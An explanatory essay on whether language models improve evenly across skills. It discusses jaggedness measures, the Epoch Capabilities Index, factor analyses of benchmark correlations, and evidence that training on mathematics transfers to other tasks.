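# Do Language Models Improve Evenly Across Tasks, or Does Their Architecture Hold Some Skills Back?

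## What would it mean for language models to improve evenly?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models now write software, draft reports and prove theorems. Researchers track their progress mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. Scores on most benchmarks have risen fast, but not all at the same rate. The unevenness may be a temporary effect of how developers train the models, or it may come from the design of their neural networks. The answer matters to anyone who uses a high score in one subject to predict progress in another.

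The end of 2026 offers an extreme case. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, which he had found by working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on the Lean community blog. A month earlier, the research group Epoch AI had tested leading models on tasks from its own office, such as designing a graphic or planning an experiment. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would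 have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

### How a language model works

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, or punctuation marks. The network uses the text so far to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris", while after "My favourite city is", it spreads over many names. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. An essay of a thousand words takes more than a thousand runs. The model cannot delete a token it has already written, though it can write a correction later in the text.

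Almost all current language models use a network design called the transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers often thousands long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how relevant every earlier token is and adds a mixture of their information, weighted by relevance, to the token's own vector. In "Maria dropped the glass and it broke", attention can add information about the glass to the vector for "it". The feed-forward part then puts each vector separately through the same small network. After the last layer, the program converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of computation it can do in a row before it must produce a token.

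Each layer's computation depends on the network's parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes how prediction improves smoothly, along a mathematical curve called a power law, as parameters, text and computation grow in the right proportions. This regularity is behind much of the investment in AI, but it doesn't guarantee even progress across skills, because it concerns an average over all the text, which can improve smoothly while one skill jumps and another barely moves.

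Supervised fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a much smaller set of example answers. The model learns to imitate them, so it becomes more likely to answer a question than to continue it with more questions.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no example answers. The model attempts a task many times, and an automatic check, such as a test suite or a proof checker, passes or fails each attempt. The algorithm then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. Because the model is not imitating examples, it can find methods that no example contained. For work that no program can check, such as an essay, developers can base the reward on human ratings or another model's grades, which are less reliable.

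In chain of thought, a model writes intermediate text before giving its answer. Developers can use it with or without further training. Given 17 × 24, the model may write that 17 × 20 is 340 and that 17 × 4 is 68 before it gives 408. Later runs of the network take those results as input, so the model can carry out a longer calculation than its layers allow in a single run. Reinforcement learning can reward the chains that end in correct answers, which is one reason developers often use the two together.

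### Ranking, pace and transfer

The claim that language models improve evenly could mean that models rank in the same order on every task, so that the best model at mathematics is also the best at writing. It could also mean that every skill improves at the same rate over time, or that training on one kind of task improves performance on another. One of these can easily be true while another is false, as some invented scores out of 100 show.

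| Model | Mathematics | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 40 |
| Medium | 45 | 47 |
| Large | 70 | 54 |
| Large, after extra training on mathematics alone | 90 | 54 |

The small, medium and large models rank in the same order on both subjects, and their scores on the two correlate perfectly. Yet mathematics rises by 25 points from one model to the next, and explanation by only 7. The extra training in the last row adds 20 points to mathematics and nothing to explanation, so transfer is zero. The models rank the same on both subjects because their imaginary developer gave each larger model more text and computation, which improved each skill separately. A forecaster who drew a line through the first three rows would have expected the last model to score about 60 on explanation.

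It is easy to make the same mistake with real scores. Researchers who look for a common factor behind many benchmark results tend to find a dominant one. Kearns analyzed a large collection of public results and concluded that this factor appears to be a proxy for model size. Such a finding is compatible with transfer but isn't evidence for it.

Even the ranking of the leading models depends partly on the task. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a single score that Epoch AI fits to results on many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the index by 166 to 164 but trails it by 164 to 167 on the software-engineering version, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A lead on the index also doesn't guarantee work of professional quality. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found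 that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for its employees.

Even improvement is hard to define because a point on one benchmark can represent more progress than a point on another. The 7-point gain in explanation might be a greater advance than the 25-point gain in mathematics if scores on the explanation test are hard to raise. Comparing gains requires a common standard, usually human performance.

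### Jaggedness

Jaggedness is a profile of strengths and weaknesses that is uneven by human standards. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this unevenness in computers as early as 1988, pointing out that high-level reasoning takes relatively little computation, while perception, which people manage without effort, takes a great deal. The term comes from Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who studied knowledge workers using AI in 2023 and found that the tasks it could do did not match the ones people thought were easy.

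At Google DeepMind, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a way to put a number on it. For each task they take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. The result, z, is the model's distance from the human average in units of human variation. In their example they cap z at 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman skill does not swamp the rest. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the model's z values over N tasks, where z̄ is their mean:

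J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

A model gets a J of 0 if the gap between its performance and people's is the same on every task, whether it does better or worse than they do.

Their worked example uses two tasks. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest with 15 questions, the human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which gives a z of 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% and the model scored 41%, which gives a z of −1.02 and a J of 1.50 across the two tasks. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, did better on both tasks but gained more on the puzzles, and J fell to 0.91. Two tasks cannot establish a trend, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to illustrate the method.

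The choice of humans to compare against matters as much as the choice of tasks. Students who sit the AIME have already qualified through an earlier contest. If the comparison were with adults in general, most of whom would solve very few of the problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score would almost certainly hit the cap of 3, and J would rise to about 2.0 even though the model was the same. People's skills are uneven too, and the index counts a model as even if its skills follow the human pattern.

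The weak spots have also changed, and Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the gaps in Anthropic's newest public model no longer consist of simple errors or invented facts. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, had the model rebuild a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It produced a website covering 35 works, and his checks turned up no major errors. But the first version was joyless, the next was a children's game with bells to ring, and the model identified neither fault until he complained. Mollick was unsure whether to blame the model, his own instructions or a difference in taste. Such a lapse is hard to express as a z value, because someone would first have to score many people on the same judgement.

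### Three explanations and a test

According to the general-ability explanation, one underlying ability drives performance on most tasks, but some tasks depend on it more than others. Competition mathematics may depend on it heavily and graphic design only lightly. If this is right, scores on different benchmarks should be correlated even among models of the same size, and training on mathematics should improve performance on other tasks too. Skills that depend on this ability should improve as it grows, even if no one works on them specifically.

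According to the training-allocation explanation, skills improve where developers supply data, graders and compute, and lag elsewhere. A model can practise proofs continuously because Lean checks each one exactly, whereas no program can check as exactly whether a chart is clear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, came close to this view when he forecast, in a comment on the Riemann proof, that the methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). His forecast allows for wide gains among testable tasks. If the explanation is right, a lagging skill will improve once somebody builds a good grader or dataset for it, and training on one skill will do little for skills that need different practice.

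The architectural explanation is that models improve unevenly because of how the network computes, stores and outputs information. The fixed number of layers, or writing from left to right without revision, might hold some skills back. If so, the same weaknesses should appear in transformers from different companies, persist through large changes in training, and shift when the design changes. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "a structural property of current architectures and scaling paradigms", but this phrase does not separate architecture from scale, and the research they cite for it does not isolate the effect of either. Later in the paper, they suggest that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may increase jaggedness by pushing models towards specific goals, which is closer to an explanation based on training allocation.

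All three can be partly true, and each fits the contrast between the Riemann proof and the rejected office work. Mathematics may depend more on a general ability. It certainly has the better automatic checker, and a proof in Lean is entirely text, unlike a graphic. A professional mathematician also worked on the proof alongside the model.

One skill's lag behind another counts as architectural only if it persists after researchers equalise data, reward and compute between the two, or if it shrinks when they change only the architecture. Suppose a model is two human standard deviations above average in mathematics and average in explanation. Researchers then give explanation as much useful data, as reliable a grader and as much compute as mathematics had, and its score rises to 1.5 while mathematics stays at two. Training accounts for three quarters of the gap, and architecture for at most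 the remaining half a standard deviation. Architecture may account for even less, since explanation could be harder for a network of any design.

Changing only the architecture gives clearer evidence, provided that researchers measure the gap between the two skills as well as the scores. A new design that raises both skills by half a standard deviation is better, but it doesn't narrow the gap.

Both experiments are hard to control. A proof checker is nearly infallible and far more reliable than any judge of essays, so researchers can match the number of rewards more easily than their quality. A new architecture often uses a different amount of computation per token, so an improvement that seems to come from the design may come from the difference in compute. Tools can also hide a weakness, because a model with a calculator gets long division right even if its layers cannot do it. Researchers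 therefore also have to keep the harness the same, which is the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and instructions during a test.

Outsiders may not know which architecture they are testing when they test the strongest commercial models. The newsletter Latent Space describes GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped", which would mean some of its layers run more than once for each token. If so, a comparison between Astra and a rival mixes the effects of a difference in design with the effects of every difference in data, reward and compute between the two companies.

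## Do scores on different benchmarks rise together?

Scores on different benchmarks mostly rise together. Epoch AI used the results in its public database to measure how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the same models. Its measure, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The median was 0.73 across 17 benchmarks (15 by the count in Epoch AI's newsletter). Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different ones, so a model's rank on one benchmark is nearly as good a guide to its rank on a benchmark from another category as to its rank on one from the same category.

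Even with a correlation of 0.68, a model that beats another on one benchmark often loses to it on the other. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two randomly chosen models on one benchmark is also better on the other about three times in four, rising to four times in five at a correlation of 0.79. Some of Epoch's correlations are also based on very few models, since each pair of benchmarks needed only five in common. With five models, a single one dropping from first place to third lowers a perfect correlation to 0.7.

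### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this agreement to justify placing all models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index lists 41 component benchmarks. Few models have results on most of them, so Epoch links the benchmarks through the models they share. It does this with item response theory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that educational testers developed this technique to compare students who had taken different exams.

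Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula at the core of the index:

predicted score(m, b) = σ(α_b[C_m − D_b]) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b[C_m − D_b]))

Here m is a model and b is a benchmark. C_m is the model's capability, or ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50%. The slope α_b determines how sharply the expected score rises as capability passes D_b. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 has an ECI of 150.

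For example, we can use GPT-5 mini's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to predict the score of GPT-5 nano, another small version of GPT-5. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini at its medium setting has an ECI of 141.96 and scored 19%. If FrontierMath has a slope of 0.1, its difficulty is 14.5 points above GPT-5 mini's ECI, at 156.46, because σ(−1.45) is 0.19. GPT-5 nano has an ECI of 138.81, so the number inside the function is 0.1 × (138.81 − 156.46), or −1.765, and the predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^1.765), about 15%. Its actual score was 8%.

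The 7-point miss is a residual. A steeper slope would fit these two models better, but the same slope has to fit every other model with a FrontierMath score. Until November 2026, Epoch chose the values of C, D and α that minimized the sum of squared residuals over the whole dataset, with a small penalty on extreme values. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the replacement for this method, which gives better-justified ranges for each score and allows direct comparisons between models.

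The curve also explains why equal gains in capability produce unequal gains in score. In this example, a model whose capability rises from 146 to 156 goes from about 26% to 49% on FrontierMath, while one that rises from 176 to 186 goes from 88% to 95%. If scores rise more slowly near the top of a benchmark, the flattening of the curve may therefore be the only cause.

Epoch finds that a single number per model predicts benchmark scores with small errors. If skills were unrelated, the errors would be large. The index has a median rank correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks in the correlation study, and the lowest correlation is 0.46. Some agreement is inevitable because the index is partly calculated from those benchmarks.

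### A large first component and a small second one

The ECI assumes a single dimension, but principal component analysis can reveal more. It treats each model as a row of benchmark scores and finds the weighted sum of those scores that varies most across models, called the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

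How much the first component captures depends on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If K benchmarks all have the same variance, and every pair has the same positive correlation r, its share of the total variance is

[1 + (K − 1)r] / K

The share is 50% for two unrelated benchmarks, which is no more than either would hold alone, and 95% for two that correlate at 0.9.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham ran this analysis on the data behind the ECI and found that the first component explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar. Among the benchmarks with the largest weights, they ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest set of FrontierMath problems. A model's total on this component is therefore close to an ordinary average of its scores.

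The second component was much smaller. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model works as an agent, carrying out office tasks (0.42 for The Agent Company) or operating a computer (0.35 for OSWorld). It gave negative weights to video understanding (−0.35 for VideoMME), a visual test called VPCT (−0.28) and FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26). A colleague of Burnham's said that this mixture was simply Claude. The five models that scored highest on the component were all Anthropic's, and the five that scored lowest, including GPT-5, were all OpenAI's.

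To check whether such a pattern could arise by chance, Burnham compared the components with those from random data of the same shape. The first component was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. The Claude component would be weak evidence on its own, but it matches Anthropic's publicly known work on agentic coding.

### What release dates do to a correlation

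Benchmark scores can have a strong first component even if the skills they measure are unrelated. Suppose developers improve two unrelated skills every year. A model's score on each skill is then a trend, which depends on the model's release date, plus a separate deviation. Let the trend have a variance of 9 across the sample, and let the deviations be independent with a variance of 1. Each score has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10. The two scores share only the trend, so their covariance is 9 and their correlation is 9/10, or 0.9. A principal component analysis would put 95% of the variance in the first component.

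Among models released on the same date, the trend is constant. Only the deviations differ, and the correlation is zero.

The correlation also depends on how long a period the sample covers. If a shorter period reduces the trend variance from 9 to 1, the correlation falls to 0.5, although nothing about the skills has changed. The period covered also affects Epoch's real data. The results for METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task a model can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and nearly any benchmark will rank models so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking has more room to differ from those of other benchmarks. But models now improve a good deal even over a short period. Epoch AI estimates that the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared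 in September 2024.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested whether benchmark scores still rise together once their trend over time is removed. The analysis covered 19 models with complete scores on five older benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond. Before the correction, the first component explained 90% of the variance, compared with 40–60% in typical batteries of intelligence tests for people. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and repeated the analysis on the differences from that line. The first component still explained 77% of the variance, and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71.

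In the invented example, this correction would have brought the correlation to zero. So release date alone doesn't explain why scores rise together, at least on these five benchmarks. But Krakauer's correction doesn't account for differences in size and training computation between models released in the same month, and a large model tends to beat a small one on everything. The correction also assumes that progress follows a straight line, and 19 models is a small sample.

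Krakauer goes further and argues that the general factor hides specialization. After he subtracted the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turned negative, with an average of −0.24 across the ten. Most of this effect comes from the subtraction itself. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so subtracting it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to nearly zero. A high remainder on one benchmark has to be offset by lower ones on the others, and if the variances are equal, the average correlation must be about −1/4.

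MATH and GPQA Diamond remained positively correlated (0.59), as did GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53), but GSM8K and GPQA Diamond were negatively correlated (−0.80). Krakauer calls the first pair reasoning and the second execution. But the first pair is also harder than the second, and the two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, are in different pairs. Difficulty may therefore explain the grouping just as well as a division between kinds of skill.

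Krakauer also reports that the general factor weakened over time. On four of the benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among the eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among the seven from the next six months, and 64% among the four that followed, when models trained for long reasoning arrived. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. In that last period, the leading models were also scoring near the maximum on some of these tests, so small accidental differences could change their ranking.

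### Four thousand open models

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) covers far more models, with over 4,000 from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. It analyzes the models' answers to individual questions instead of their total scores. Its method, confirmatory factor analysis, starts with a hypothesis about which hidden abilities produce the answers, then measures how well that hypothesis reproduces the correlations between questions. The paper compares six hypotheses about the leaderboard's six benchmarks.

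| Hypothesis | Misfit (RMSEA) | Prediction of held-out answers (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general ability that acts through six narrower ones | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six abilities that correlate with each other | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability plus six unrelated narrower ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general ability plus six narrower ones that correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

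RMSEA measures how far the correlations implied by a hypothesis are from the observed ones, so lower is better. AUC is the probability that the fitted hypothesis gives a correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a wrong one, measured on answers left out of the fitting; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last hypothesis has the lowest RMSEA but predicts new answers poorly, which suggests it is flexible enough to fit noise in the data. Hardy and colleagues chose a general ability plus six unrelated narrower ones, which does well on both measures.

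A statistical model with six unrelated abilities predicts the held-out answers equally well, because a language model's other answers on the same benchmark are already a good guide to the missing one. But it fits the data worst because it cannot explain why the benchmarks correlate. A model with one general ability explains the correlations better but predicts somewhat less accurately. The data therefore contain both a common factor and narrower ones, though a narrower factor may reflect a benchmark's question format as much as a skill.

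The part of performance that benchmarks have in common is closely related to model size. Hardy and colleagues attribute about 40% of the variation in scores to differences linked to size, and they find that this general factor grows with size at a very stable rate across different groups of models. Kearns's analysis gave a similar result. However, larger models could do better on one benchmark and worse on another.

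Many of the leaderboard's entries are modified or merged copies of a few base models, so its 4,000 entries provide much less independent evidence than 4,000 unrelated models would. The identity of the contributor accounted for about 9% of the variation relevant to rankings, more than the architecture label did. Contributors differ in training data and methods, among other things, so this result gives some support to the training-allocation explanation. It is only weak evidence against the architectural explanation, because the labels mostly distinguish variants of the transformer.

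### Deep or contingent

Burnham offers two interpretations of the first component. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that developers must improve individually. Scores still rise together because customers want a model that does many things, so developers work on all of them.

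The history of AI has examples of both narrow and broad ability. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict ordinary web text overtook specialized programs on one language task after another.

The deep reading is a strong form of the general-ability explanation, and the contingent reading is close to the training-allocation explanation. Burnham points out that benchmark scores would look roughly the same under either reading. He takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent one. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and if that work had raised a single general ability, the resulting models should also have been exceptional at advanced mathematics, but they were not. He gives more weight to the money that developers spend on specialized training tasks for particular industries, since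 they would have little need for these tasks if every improvement automatically carried over to other areas. Even this evidence is not decisive, because a developer might buy specialized tasks and find that training on them also helps elsewhere.

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people for more than a century. Krakauer recounts how Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that scores on different mental tests correlate and proposed general intelligence as the cause. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the scores would correlate even without a single general ability if each test drew on many small abilities and different tests happened to share some of them.

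Thomson's account suggests that a language model's improvement on one task would partly transfer to others, and that more would transfer between tasks with more parts in common. Competition mathematics and programming, for example, both require a model to keep track of intermediate results and notice contradictions. Practice at either could strengthen these common parts without improving the rest of the other skill. Tasks such as algebra and page layout have little in common, so transfer between them would be small.

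Burnham suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and whose answers have not leaked into training data, then checking whether scores on it correlate with the first component. In the deep world, they should. But outsiders don't know what developers trained on, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Researchers also tend to notice new benchmarks on which the best models do badly, which biases the search towards exceptions. A direct experiment would train a model on one skill and measure its other skills.

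The two readings have different implications for forecasting. If the contingent reading is right, developers have to pay for every percentage point on every benchmark, and broad progress will continue only as long as they can afford it. Burnham sees no limit in principle to how many skills they could cover this way. Forecasters could then extrapolate from past scores with some success, but they would have to watch budgets and training plans to know when the trend will change.

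Correlations between benchmark scores are almost useless for testing whether architecture holds some skills back. They depend only on differences between models, and a weakness that all transformers share lowers every score without changing how the models rank. If the architecture lowered every model's explanation score by 20 points, the correlation between explanation and mathematics scores would stay the same.

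### Missing scores and the choice of benchmarks

Much of the data in these analyses is missing. Krakauer's full table has 39 models and 14 benchmarks, and 58% of its cells are empty. The gaps follow a pattern, because researchers seldom run old models on new benchmarks or new models on old ones. Krakauer kept only the 19 models with complete results. Burnham kept models with at least eight scores and filled each gap with a weighted average from the five nearest neighbours, the cases with the most similar known results.

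Filling gaps in this way probably makes the first component look stronger than it is. If a model is ordinary on most tests but terrible at video, and nobody has tested it on video, it will be given an ordinary video score because its neighbours have ordinary video scores. Its weakness then won't appear in the data.

Developers' own reports introduce another bias, since a company can publish only the results that make its model look good. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running some benchmarks itself and collecting other results from independent leaderboards. It also requires at least four results before it gives a model an ECI. It cannot fully correct for developers who train with particular benchmarks in mind, and it warns that the index may overrate some models as a result.

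The choice of benchmarks can decide which of two models comes out ahead. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra 62 points on its index of coding agents, seven more than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra leads by 19 points on Terminal-Bench (56% to 37%) and by eight on a test of questions about software (62% to 54%). But Sol leads by four on DeepSWE (72% to 68%), so an index built on that benchmark alone would have put Sol ahead.

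Some kinds of work are also missing. The ECI needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch leaves out leaderboards such as WebDev Arena, which use chess-style ratings. Scoring rules are easiest to write for tasks with right or wrong answers, so judgement and taste, on which Mollick found the newest models uneven, have little influence on the first component. The strength of that component is good evidence that scorable skills rise together. There is much less evidence about other professional work, and Hong's tests on Epoch's own work are a reason for caution.

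Perfect scores cause a more technical problem, because the logistic curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so a perfect score would correspond to infinite capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives the model 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, and Epoch AI now lists a best score of 100% on the same benchmark. An analyst can clip a perfect score to a slightly lower figure, but the capability estimate then depends on the figure chosen. With a slope of 0.1 and no other benchmark to go by, a score of 99% puts a model 46 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% puts it 69 points above. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) raised this problem within days of the new method's appearance. Including other benchmarks reduces the effect, but scores at the ceiling are still a poor basis for ranking the strongest models.

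### Differences at the frontier

The leading models were all released within a few months of each other, so the common trend matters less among them and the differences between companies are easier to see. Epoch measures these differences with versions of the index for single domains. To calculate a model's Math-ECI, Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the model's capability from its mathematics results alone. It calculates the SWE-ECI in the same way from software engineering results. A model with a Math-ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, and less well elsewhere.

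Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found that, by this measure, most generations of Anthropic's Claude models scored higher in software and lower in mathematics than their general index would predict. The gap in mathematics may be closing, as Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had mathematics scores within a point of their general scores. These comparisons are with other language models, so a model with a low Math-ECI can still be far better at mathematics than most people.

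GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, is stronger in math than in software. Lee gives it a Math-ECI of 170, which was a record at the time and is six points above its SWE-ECI. At the frontier's recent pace, six points is about five months of progress. Claude Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra in software by 167 to 164, a gap of less than three months. These differences are small compared with the progress of the whole field, but large enough to change which model a programmer should choose.

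This problem would remain even if the general score were certain. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the probability that Astra is more capable overall than Fable 5.1 at 99% under the new method. Their figures also show a shift in the scale, with Astra now at 169 instead of 166 and Claude Fable 5.2 leading with 174. Lee's domain scores come from the earlier calculation, so they aren't directly comparable with the new general ones.

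Plotting the Math-ECI and the SWE-ECI over several years can't show which skill has improved faster, because Epoch scales both to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Suppose a mathematics benchmark and a software benchmark each have a difficulty of 140, and two models have general scores of 130 and 150. The older model gets 12% in mathematics and 27% in software, while the newer one gets 88% and 73%. Scores rose more in mathematics, but the fit accounts for this by giving the mathematics benchmark a slope of 0.2 and the software benchmark a slope of 0.1. When Epoch converts the scores back into capability, the newer model gets 140 + 2/0.2 = 150 in mathematics and 140 + 1/0.1 = 150 in software. The older one gets 130 in both, so the converted scores no longer show the faster gain in mathematics.

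The domain versions can still show a sudden jump, or show one company's models catching up in a subject, as Claude models may have done in mathematics.

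## Does training on mathematics improve other skills?

Training a language model on mathematics can improve its programming, science and planning, but it helps instruction-following much less and can even harm it. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this directly instead of relying on correlations between benchmarks. They trained copies of one model on mathematics alone and tested them on other subjects. The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on all twelve benchmarks. A copy trained to imitate written solutions gained nearly as much in mathematics but became far worse at following instructions. Later experiments trace much of this difference to the training data and the length of training.

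### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues sort their benchmarks into three groups of four: mathematics, other reasoning (programming, science, planning and medical exams) and non-reasoning. The last group covers questions about a conversation, common sense about time, instruction-following and telling facts from inventions. For each benchmark, they divide the model's gain by its score before training, then average these relative gains within each group to get ΔR. The Transferability Index compares a group's average with the one for mathematics:

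TI = 100 × ΔR(group) / ΔR(mathematics)

An index of 50 means the relative gain in the other skills was half as large as in mathematics. If mathematics improved, a negative index means the other skills got worse.

For example, the copy of Qwen3-14B (an open model with 14 billion parameters) trained with reinforcement learning improved its score on the 2024 AIME contest from 13.0% to 55.7%, a relative gain of 3.28. Its average relative gain across all four mathematics benchmarks is (3.28 + 3.09 + 0.45 + 0.21) / 4 = 1.76. The average for the non-reasoning group is (1.82 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.14) / 4 = 0.52, so the index is 29.3.

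Most of that figure comes from one benchmark, CoQA, which tests answering questions about a conversation. The CoQA score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, a relative gain of 1.82. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5. The score on IFEval, which measures instruction-following, rose only slightly, from 69.2% to 70.0%.

Dividing by the gain in mathematics also distorts the index, because a small gain magnifies the loss on other tasks. One copy, which imitated solutions with long reasoning, had an average relative loss of 65% on non-reasoning tasks and a relative gain of 157% in mathematics, giving it an index of −41.2. Another copy, which imitated solutions without long reasoning, lost only 45% on the non-reasoning tasks, but its index is −250.2 because it gained just 18% in mathematics. The raw scores are therefore a better guide than the index.

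### Imitation and reinforcement learning compared

Before training their own models, Huan and colleagues surveyed more than 20 open ones. Their table of indices includes nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning and six by reinforcement learning. All nine fine-tuned models have a negative index for non-reasoning tasks, from −3.1 to −166.3, though eight have a positive index for other reasoning tasks. Five of the six models trained by reinforcement learning have positive indices for both kinds of task.

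However, the two sets of models had different starting points. Seven of the nine fine-tuned models began as models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, so they had more to lose. The other six all began as base models, which have only been through pretraining and so have more room to improve.

The controlled experiment removes this difference. Huan and colleagues collected 47,000 mathematics problems and trained separate copies of the base version of Qwen3-14B on them. For fine-tuning, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. For reinforcement learning, the copy made 16 attempts at each problem and got a reward for each correct answer. The table compares the base model with the copy fine-tuned to imitate long reasoning and the copy trained by reinforcement learning.

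| Benchmark | Base model (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
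| IFEval (instruction-following) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (fact or invention) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

On other reasoning tasks, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning are closer than the paper's indices suggest. The paper reports 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for fine-tuning, but the scores in its table give about 84 and 86. Both indices depend mostly on the planning benchmark, and without it they fall to 15 for reinforcement learning and roughly zero for fine-tuning.

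Some of these changes are too large to be changes in skill. HaluEval tests whether a model can tell factual text from invented text, so guessing should score about 50%. A model that scores 2.3% is probably not answering in the format the scoring software requires. The base model's 10.7% on a multiple-choice planning test is suspicious for the same reason, and part of its later gain may come from learning the answer format. The rise in programming scores from 29.7% to 40.6% after training on mathematics alone is harder to explain this way and is good evidence of transfer.

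### Why imitation might do more damage

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training text comes from. Fine-tuning makes the model copy everything in someone else's solution, including phrasing unrelated to the mathematics. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, which contain only what it might already have written, so it mostly shifts probability between things the model already does.

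They tested this account by comparing each copy's next-token probabilities with the base model's. Their measure, KL divergence, is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log[P(x) / Q(x)]

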